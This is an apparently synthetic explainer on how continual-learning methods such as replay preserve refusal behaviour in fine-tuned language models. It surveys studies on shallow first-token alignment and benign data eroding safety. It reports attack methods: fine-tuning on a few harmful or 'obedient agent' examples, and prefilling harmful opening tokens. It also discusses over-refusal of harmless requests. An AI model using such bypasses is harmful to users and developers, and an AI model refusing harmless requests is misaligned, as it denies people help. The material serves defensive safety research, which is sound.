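# How well replay and other continual learning methods preserve safety behaviour in language models

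## What does it mean for a model to forget its safety training?

Continual learning is the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks without each new task erasing what the model learned from earlier ones. Researchers developed most of its methods on image classifiers and game-playing programs, and judged them by how much accuracy the model kept. More recently, several groups have applied these methods to language models to preserve *safety dispositions*, which are learned tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully or avoiding biased answers. Later training can weaken these dispositions even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

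### How training gives a model its behaviour

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. The network computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of error is *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, and a training step moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

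Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous general collection of text. The resulting model writes fluently but hasn't been specifically trained on what to refuse. Safety training comes next, usually in two forms. In supervised training, developers write or collect prompts with the answers they want and train the model on those answers. In preference learning, a person or another model marks the better of two answers, and developers use these comparisons to train the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. The *starting model* is the safety-trained model before any further training.

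Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised data set, such as a firm's own code or a set of mathematics problems. *Plain fine-tuning* trains only on the new task and does nothing to protect earlier behaviour. Many experiments use the method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which needs less computing power. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Freezing the original weights does not by itself preserve safety, because the model's answers depend on the sum, and a small correction can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

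### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, under the name catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round they were at zero. McCloskey and Cohen compared this with a human study in which volunteers who learned a second list of word pairs forgot the first list only gradually.

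Networks forget because they use the same weights for every task. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from the examples it has seen, but it also means that new training can damage old knowledge. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), training on task B changes the weights that mattered for task A because the loss for B contains no term for mistakes on A. Early researchers knew this would happen but hoped it would be mild. They thought the effects of many small weight changes on older tasks might largely cancel out.

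*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network that forgets one task when trained on another can learn both if training alternates between them, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. Developers could therefore avoid forgetting by retraining on all the old and new data each time, but this is expensive and requires data they may no longer have. Methods that reduce forgetting also tend to make new learning harder, a tension known as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

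"Forgetting" can mean that a model no longer gives the answers it learned, or that the knowledge is gone from its weights. The simplest test is to ask the old questions again and count the failures. Another is to measure how long the network takes to relearn the old material. Some networks that failed every old question relearned the answers very quickly, so traces of the knowledge must have survived in the weights, although French notes that later work also found forgetting that was not this shallow. Like the first test, safety tests measure only the model's current answers, and a high rate of harmful answers can occur whether or not traces of the safety training remain in the weights.

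### Safety training as task 1

A continual learning problem is a sequence of tasks, $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$. While the model trains on one task it has free access to the data for that task only, apart from whatever small store of earlier examples the method allows. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, fit safety into this scheme by treating safety training as $T_1$ and a customer's data as $T_2$. They have in mind a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The company controls the safety data and the training procedure, while the customer uploads the new data. If $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ stands for the weights of the starting model and $\theta^*$ for the weights after fine-tuning, the aim is

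$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

that is, the loss on the safety examples should stay about where it was while the loss on the customer's data falls. Plain fine-tuning attends to the second loss and ignores the first. The customer's data may also contain harmful examples, by accident or design. In that case the new data teach the opposite of the safety training, and the problem goes beyond forgetting.

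Longer sequences follow the same pattern. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on code, German-language summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Their safety examples come from a different kind of source than those of Alssum and colleagues, which matters for interpreting the results. Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that merely look harmful, so the examples they later replay come from the real task 1. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started with chat models that Mistral and Meta had already trained, and used safety examples from a separate public collection to stand in for a task 1 they had not run themselves.

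*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats preserving safety as a different problem from remembering old tasks, and argues that continual learning methods address only the second. It requires the weights to stay inside a "safety basin" throughout training. This basin is the connected region around the starting model where harmful answers remain below a set threshold. The developer should also not need fresh safety data at each step. The requirement is stricter than the usual continual learning objective, which adds a penalty for forgetting to the loss on the new task and so allows some loss of safety if the gain on the new task is large enough. Bach and colleagues cannot enforce the limit directly, because checking it means testing the model under many small changes to its weights, and the resulting score has no usable gradient.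 Instead, they control which examples the model trains on.

### Four families of remedy and their rivals

*Replay* mixes examples of earlier behaviour from a fixed store, called a replay buffer, into later training. The model can train on the stored answers (experience replay, or ER), on the starting model's logits for them (dark experience replay, or DER), or on both (DER++). *Selection* chooses which examples to use, either by finding a small subset that represents the whole data set (a coreset) or, as Bach and colleagues do, by leaving out the new-task examples with the largest gradients. *Gradient projection* removes the part of a training update that would damage earlier behaviour, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. *Generative replay* trains on examples that a model produces, which helps when the original data are missing.

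These families overlap. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's projection method also relies on a buffer, because it needs stored examples to work out which updates would do damage. Developers also combine methods from different families. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from the open model Nemotron 3 Super. Its training mixture included some of Nemotron's original post-training data and replay examples generated by the unmodified Nemotron. The developers could use the original data only because it is public.

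Three other approaches regularly appear as rivals in the same experiments. The first is a penalty on changes to the weights. Its standard version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who compare it to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

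Here $F_i$ estimates the importance of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The method needs no stored examples during the new training, but it does need accurate estimates of importance, which are difficult to get in a large network.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses no old data. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed it for image recognition systems whose original training data were unavailable. The method runs the new task's inputs through the old model and penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, a technique called distillation. van de Ven and colleagues caution that new inputs are not always suitable for preserving what a model learned from old tasks. This matters for safety because a customer's mathematics problems, for example, contain no harmful requests, so distilling on them can protect refusals only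 indirectly.

Model merging combines the weights of several models after training. MagMax, the version that Alssum and colleagues tested, computes how far each weight moved from its pretrained value after safety training and after the new task, keeps the larger movement, scales it, and adds it to the pretrained weight.

### The measures

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a chat model that can already summarise reports on mathematics problems. To measure the effects, testers send both the original and the fine-tuned model 200 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests that sound harmful ("How do I kill a process on my computer?"), 100 mathematics problems and 100 reports to summarise.

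| Invented results | Starting model | After plain fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered harmfully | 10 of 200 (5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 8 of 100 (8%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Mathematics problems solved | 20% | 45% | 44% |
| Acceptable summaries | 80% | 72% | 78% |

The top row gives the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Lower is safer. Many of these tests make the harmful request directly, without the trickery that the word "attack" suggests. The second row gives the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests, worded like harmful ones, that the model refuses. Both rates are needed because a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero but be useless. In the invented case, replay seems to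 have almost no drawbacks if you read only the ASR and the mathematics score, but the model would refuse a quarter of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions from the company's customers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado concluded from their own measurements that task scores cannot reveal this problem.

The mathematics row is the *new-task score*, how well the model does what it was just taught. The summaries show *old-task retention*, how much of its earlier performance it keeps. For the latter, continual learning has a standard formula, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato named backward transfer:

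$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

$R_{i,i}$ is the model's score on task $i$ just after learning it, and $R_{T,i}$ is its score on the same task after learning the last of the $T$ tasks. Negative backward transfer means forgetting. Suppose summarising and mathematics are the only two tasks, and the starting model's 80% is its score just after it learned to summarise. Backward transfer is then −8 points after plain fine-tuning and −2 with replay. Researchers report it alongside average accuracy because the average can mislead. As van de Ven and colleagues observe, a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that learned the first perfectly but failed to learn the second.

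Four collections of test requests recur in the safety experiments. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests and are used to measure ASR. XSTest and OR-Bench are used to measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has many more, including a particularly difficult subset called OR-Bench-hard. Reading thousands of answers by hand would be slow, so other language models judge them. Alssum and colleagues used Llama Guard to decide whether an answer was harmful, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a classifier trained specifically for HarmBench. Both teams used a model called WildGuard to detect refusals.

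ASRs from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Alssum and colleagues report an average over AdvBench, DirectHarm and HexPhi, whereas the main ASR in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado comes from 240 HarmBench requests, so one answer changes it by 0.4 percentage points. Models also differ before fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model initially answered 52.1% of the HarmBench requests harmfully. Their Llama model answered only 5.8% harmfully, but it refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. A method that perfectly preserved either model's behaviour would also preserve these faults.

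### Two meanings of "as well as accuracy"

Whether a method protects safety as well as it protects task accuracy depends on which tasks are measured. In continual learning papers, task accuracy usually means accuracy on the old tasks, while in safety papers it usually means accuracy on the new one. *FOREVER* (2026), a study of when to replay old examples to a language model, compares replay schedules by overall performance and backward transfer. Alssum and colleagues report ASR alongside "utility", which is the model's score in mathematics, sentiment classification or coding, depending on which the customer's data had just taught. A good utility score shows that the model could still learn while its safety was being protected. It doesn't show whether safety survives better or worse than an ordinary skill would under the same method, because safety is the only old task in a two-task sequence.

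That second comparison needs at least one ordinary task in the middle of the sequence, so that the model has a chance to forget that task too. *TRACE* (2023), a benchmark for continual learning in language models, was early to support this comparison. Besides a sequence of tasks, it includes a "Safety Delta", which measures how the safety of the model's answers changes relative to the starting model, and similar measures for general ability and instruction following. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their three tasks from *TRACE*. They report final scores on all three and the average drop from peak score on the two that the model did not learn last, so their results can be used to assess both meanings of forgetting.

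## Is safety forgotten in the same way as a task skill?

We can expect a method that preserves task accuracy to preserve refusal as well only if models lose the two in similar ways. The evidence that harmless training weakens refusal goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Training on a second collection, Dolly, raised the share to 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5.

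Ten openly harmful examples raised the rates much more, to 50.0% and 88.8%. Training on harmless data weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training on helpful answers might push them towards helping with everything, but they did not test one explanation against the other. Later researchers proposed more specific mechanisms.

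### The first few words of the answer

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes these opening tokens. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

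$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability of the first harmful token multiplied by the probability of continuing the answer once it has begun. Safety training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability, leaving the second as high as it was before.

To test this, they took models with no safety training and started each answer with the words "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. They also gave the safety-trained Llama the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it completed the answer harmfully 42.1% of the time. The models with and without safety training differed most in their probabilities for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less for later tokens.

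This could explain how harmless data damage safety. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while examples in task data sets often begin with the answer itself. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first few positions, and the resulting updates may also disturb refusals, which depend on the same positions. The timing of the damage fits this explanation. When the team trained Llama to write database queries, ASR rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first 10 steps and reached only 14.9% after more than 600. For dialogue summaries, the corresponding figures were 22.1% and 25.5%.

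If the opening tokens matter so much, then protecting them should protect refusal. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by a weight

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{start}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and both probabilities depend on the request and the preceding tokens. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in a training token than the starting model was. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner. With large values on the first five tokens and small ones afterwards, ASR after training on dialogue summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1.

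In a control experiment, a weak constraint spread evenly over all positions worked almost as well on the summaries as extra protection for the first tokens, with an ASR of 3.9%. The extra protection made a large difference only when the training data were harmful. ASR was then 4.6% with the extra protection and 86.2% with the weak, even constraint. The evidence for the first-token mechanism is therefore stronger for attacks than for harmless fine-tuning. A strong constraint at every position kept the model safe but nearly stopped it from learning, with a mathematics accuracy of 2.1% compared with 41.7% after plain fine-tuning.

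Safety training can reach further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on answers that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal. This cut ASR from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and the model also lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models detect harm well beyond the opening of an answer, so the shallow part is the link between detecting harm and refusing. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer, the model's internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation was clearer the deeper they inserted it.

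### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trace the fragility of safety training to the small amount of data behind it. They call the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour *elasticity*. Their theorem concerns a large data set $D_1$ (pretraining), a much smaller one $D_2$ (alignment) and a still smaller addition $D_3$ (the new fine-tuning data). If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the first two, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ is the relative size of the addition, then

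$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the data sets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring gives more.

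The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also treats the model as fitting all three data sets together, whereas developers train on them in turn. The experiments are therefore important. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer but lost safety faster before the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in models with more pretraining and in larger models, over a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

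Unsafe answers teach the opposite of safety training, so this experiment does not show how harmless data affect safety. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on a random fifth of Dolly, then measured the KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) between each model's output probabilities and those of its pretrained and safety-trained versions. Qwen-2.5-7B ended up closer to its pretrained version (0.15) than to its safety-trained one (0.23). Llama-3.1-8B stayed much closer to its safety-trained version (0.11, against 0.55), yet its ASR tripled, from 3.2% to 9.8%. A model can evidently become considerably less safe without moving most of the way back to its pretrained version.

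The theorem depends on the sizes of the data sets and is not specific to safety. Ji and colleagues saw the same rebound when they taught models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. By this account, any skill learned from a few thousand examples should be as easy to lose as safety behaviour. Many task skills may still be retained better, because pretraining text contains far more mathematics, code and summaries than examples of an assistant refusing a request, so a pull towards pretraining does them less harm.

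### A region with a sharp edge

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, looked at what happens to safety as a model's weights change. They moved the weights $\theta$ of four open chat models in a random direction $\hat d$, scaled to the size of each layer, and measured ASR at each distance $\alpha$:

$$f(\alpha) = \text{ASR}(\theta + \alpha \hat d).$$

In all four, ASR stayed near its original level for some distance and then rose sharply. This flat region is the safety basin that Bach and colleagues later adopted as their limit. General ability, by contrast, was highest at the original weights and declined gradually. A developer who checks a model inside the basin might therefore see no sign of trouble, even though a slightly larger change would remove its safety. Tuning a penalty to keep task accuracy within a few points does not ensure that the model stays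 inside the basin.

The sharp edge may be partly due to the importance of the first tokens. Peng and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token and detected refusals by searching for standard phrases. With this setup, a small change turns a refusal into an answer if it makes the model slightly more likely to start with "Sure" than with "I cannot".

Training does not move weights at random, however, and harmless training reduces safety less sharply. Bach and colleagues used a score called VISAGE, which averages how safe a model remains under many random weight changes. Higher scores indicate a wider or deeper basin. Training on the random fifth of Dolly lowered Qwen's score from 78.5 to 57.0 and raised its ASR from 2.1% to 12.7%, so the basin shrank but safety did not collapse. The direction of the weight change also matters when comparing model sizes. Peng and colleagues found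 wider basins in larger models, while Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost safety faster. Both can be true because the first result concerns random changes and the second concerns training on unsafe answers.

### Is safety lost first?

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared forgetting of safety and ability tasks by training Llama-2 7B on one task of each kind, in both orders. The ability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions (CQA and CQA2). The safety tasks were labelling statements as toxic or not (ToxiGenQA), answering questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ), and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The table gives the accuracy lost on the first task after training on the second, in percentage points. A negative number means improvement.

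| Task pair | Ability lost after safety training | Safety lost after ability training |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and ToxiGenQA | 0.10 | 6.87 |
| ARC and BBQ | 1.02 | 43.45 |
| ARC and SaFeRDialogues | 0.38 | 3.21 |
| CQA and ToxiGenQA | −0.05 | 3.98 |
| CQA and BBQ | 16.87 | 46.85 |
| CQA and SaFeRDialogues | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| CQA2 and ToxiGenQA | 9.29 | 38.05 |
| CQA2 and BBQ | 7.37 | 13.52 |
| CQA2 and SaFeRDialogues | −1.00 | 4.36 |

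Safety scores fell more than task scores in every pair, by an average of 17.9 points against 3.8. Part of the gap arises because the safety scores had further to fall. CQA2 has yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, and the model had reached only 61.1% before it trained on ToxiGenQA. Its CQA2 score then lost 9.3 of its 11 points above guessing. In the opposite order, the ToxiGenQA score lost 38 of its 41 points above guessing, so both skills were almost wiped out. Between BBQ and CQA, safety still lost more when measured this way. BBQ lost about 72% of its margin over guessing after the model trained on CQA, while CQA lost about 34% after it trained on BBQ.

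Ung and colleagues link the difference to the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. They also found that some groups of people lost more protection than others, which they call *biased forgetting*. They measure it as the drop in accuracy for one group minus the average drop, and the largest value was 10.1 points. After all three ability tasks, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements declined most for statements about Muslims.

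The results favour putting safety training last, though a company can't do that if its customers fine-tune the model afterwards. They also provide little direct evidence about refusal, since in two of the safety tasks the model only chooses a label. SaFeRDialogues, the one task in which the model writes freely, lost the least performance.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both refusal and general ability in the same fine-tuned models. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, which brought its attack success rate (ASR) to zero. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. They tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

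| Llama-3.1-8B after extra safety training | ASR | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 59.6% | 47.2% | 69.9% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 67.6% | 27.6% | 66.5% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 11.0% | 65.3% | 85.8% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 31.2% | 63.2% | 85.2% |

Updating all the weights damaged both safety and ability, and after 5,000 examples the model scored close to chance on MMLU. After the same number of examples with LoRA, the model gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful requests. Both ability scores were as good as before, so anyone monitoring only those scores would have missed the loss of safety.

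MMLU and BoolQ largely test what a model learned in pretraining, so they are not a fair comparison for behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also taught models a skill before training them on 100 Alpaca examples, but only one of their four cases allows a clean comparison. Both models already scored above 92% on a set of science questions, so they had little to learn. On questions about news articles, Llama gained 1.6 points and then lost 6.4, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.3 and lost only 1.5. After the same amount of Alpaca data, the safety-trained version of Qwen's attack success rate rose from zero to 67.5%. This is good evidence that refusal can be more fragile than a newly learned skill, but it comes from one model and one task.

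### Erased or overridden?

Ordinary skills can collapse just as abruptly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were lost, the researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and still reached 96% when they retrained the model at the end of the new task. The model had kept the facts but no longer used them to answer that kind of question, which the researchers call *spurious forgetting*.

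They saw the same pattern in refusal. Ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" cut its safety score from 100% to zero, and ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. Guo and colleagues found that recovery also takes few examples after harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes both the sudden loss and the easy recovery to training that affects only the first few tokens.

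Guo and colleagues also looked for traces of refusal inside the fine-tuned model. They converted the internal state at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words that begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant answers. The refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This suggests that fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it.

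Guo and colleagues' other evidence for this view is weaker. Copying the last layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal words' original lead. But almost no computation follows the last layer, so the copy would transfer most of the answer in any network. Supplying the words "I'm sorry" cut one model's ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%, which they take as evidence that its safety knowledge had survived. But in 2024 Qi and colleagues found similar drops in models that had never had safety training.

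On balance, the loss of refusal looks like an extreme form of ordinary forgetting. Elasticity applies to any small body of training, and both refusals and biographical answers can vanish in a few steps and return with little retraining. Safety and task skills still differ enough in practice to affect the choice of remedy. Zheng and colleagues tried freezing the model's lower layers during new training. Freezing three layers gave the best average score on the eight tasks of *TRACE*, 53.2 against 47.4 with no freezing, but in their safety experiment the model still answered 79.6% of harmful requests. Freezing six layers cut that to 1.2%, with a slightly lower task score of 51.9. The two experiments used different Llama models and data, but they illustrate how a setting chosen for task accuracy can be far too weak for safety.

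### Two ways to be wrong

A model can fail at refusal by complying with harmful requests, which ASR measures, or by refusing harmless ones, which the over-refusal rate measures. A remedy for lost refusals can therefore overshoot and make the model refuse too much. The usual measures of forgetting have no equivalent problem, because higher accuracy on a task such as solving mathematics problems is always better.

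Suppose a model computes a refusal score for every request and refuses when the score is above zero. Scores for harmful requests average +2 and scores for harmless but alarming ones average −2, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model then answers about 2% of the harmful requests and refuses about 2% of the harmless ones. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 2, the model answers half of the harmful requests and refuses almost no harmless ones. If a remedy then raises every score by 4, the attack success rate drops to nearly zero, but the model refuses half of the harmless requests. The model remains equally good at telling the two kinds of request apart throughout, because each shift only changes where the threshold falls relative to the scores.

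Fine-tuning might instead push the two groups of scores closer together, making the model worse at distinguishing harm. Changing the threshold couldn't repair that. ASR alone can't distinguish these cases. Forgetting can even be an improvement if the starting model was too cautious, as the Llama model was in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequential replay study.

The recovery experiments have the same ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues restored safety using ten refusals and no harmless requests, then tested the model only on harmful requests. Their 99% result could mean that the model had regained its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it had learned to refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous. Guo and colleagues checked general ability after recovery and found that it was mostly preserved, apart from a 10.6-point drop on BoolQ in one case. But exam and reading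 questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model could answer them normally and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

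## What should a replay buffer teach, and what does it cost?

A developer who uses replay has to decide how many old examples to store, which prompts to include, when to train on them and what the model should learn from each. These choices affect how much accuracy the model keeps and how long training takes. For refusal, they also affect the kind of mistake the model makes, because training on too many refusals can make it more cautious than it was originally.

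### Stored answers and stored logits

Suppose that each item in the buffer $\mathcal{M}$ consists of a prompt $x'$, an answer $y'$ and the logits $z'$ that an earlier version of the model computed for that answer. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the new task and $h_\theta(x')$ the logits of the model in training. Experience replay (ER) adds the usual cross-entropy loss (CE) on the stored answers:

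$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[\text{CE}(y', h_\theta(x'))\big].$$

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, replaced the stored answer with the stored logits. Their method, dark experience replay (DER), penalises the squared distance between old and new logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[\lVert z' - h_\theta(x')\rVert_2^2\big].$$

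DER++ uses both terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER++}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[\lVert z' - h_\theta(x')\rVert_2^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[\text{CE}(y', h_\theta(x'))\big].$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each term. "Dark" refers to the information in a model's scores for the options it did not choose. For example, an image classifier's scores for a handwritten 2 show how much the digit resembles a 3, which the label alone doesn't show.

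Buzzega and colleagues worked with image classifiers and filled the buffer during training, giving every example seen so far the same chance of being in it. Some of the stored logits therefore came from a half-trained network, or from one still biased towards an earlier task. They added the correct labels in DER++ to limit the damage from such logits. The safety experiments avoid this problem because their logits come from a starting model that has already been trained, but that model may have faults of its own.

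Logits also take up far more space than answers, because a language model produces one for every entry in its vocabulary at each token of an answer. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token answer has 3.2 million logits. Storing the logits for 500 such answers takes about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes per logit.

The losses have quite different effects on a model that already behaves well. The slope of ER's cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of that token, so ER keeps raising the logit until $p$ is close to 1. The slope of DER's squared error is $2(h - z)$, which is zero while the current logit $h$ equals the stored logit $z$. For example, if the starting model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.6, ER trains the model towards 1 from the first step, whereas DER has no effect until the new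 task shifts the logits, and then it pushes them back towards the values that gave 0.6.

### How much safety data is enough?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado shuffled 500 stored examples into the 5,000 examples of each new task, so replay made up 9.1% of the data. A random batch of 16 then contains about 1.5 stored examples on average and has a $(10/11)^{16}$, or 22%, chance of containing none. The model made three passes through the data for each of three tasks, so it trained on every stored example nine times. The stored examples raised the number of weight updates per task by about 10%, from 936 to 1,032.

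The 9.1% understates how strongly replay affects the model's weights in their setup, because they averaged the loss on new examples and the loss on stored examples separately before adding them. In a batch with one stored example and 15 new ones, the stored example counts as much as the other 15 together. If the computer processes all 16 at once, the replay term is present in 78% of batches and carries about 44% of the total weight in the loss. If it processes them in groups of four, as in the team's test on Google's Gemma model, most groups contain no stored example and the figure drops to about 24%. Two developers with identical buffers can therefore report the same replay percentage but weight replay very differently.

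Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a small amount of safety data can make a model much safer. They trained LLaMA 7B, which had no safety training, on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions, and paired them with safe answers, mostly refusals. Without any safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The model's general abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test, it scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

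With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The 20,000 ordinary instructions evidently did not make up for this. Safety examples were 9.1% of the data in this run, which happens to be the same share as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

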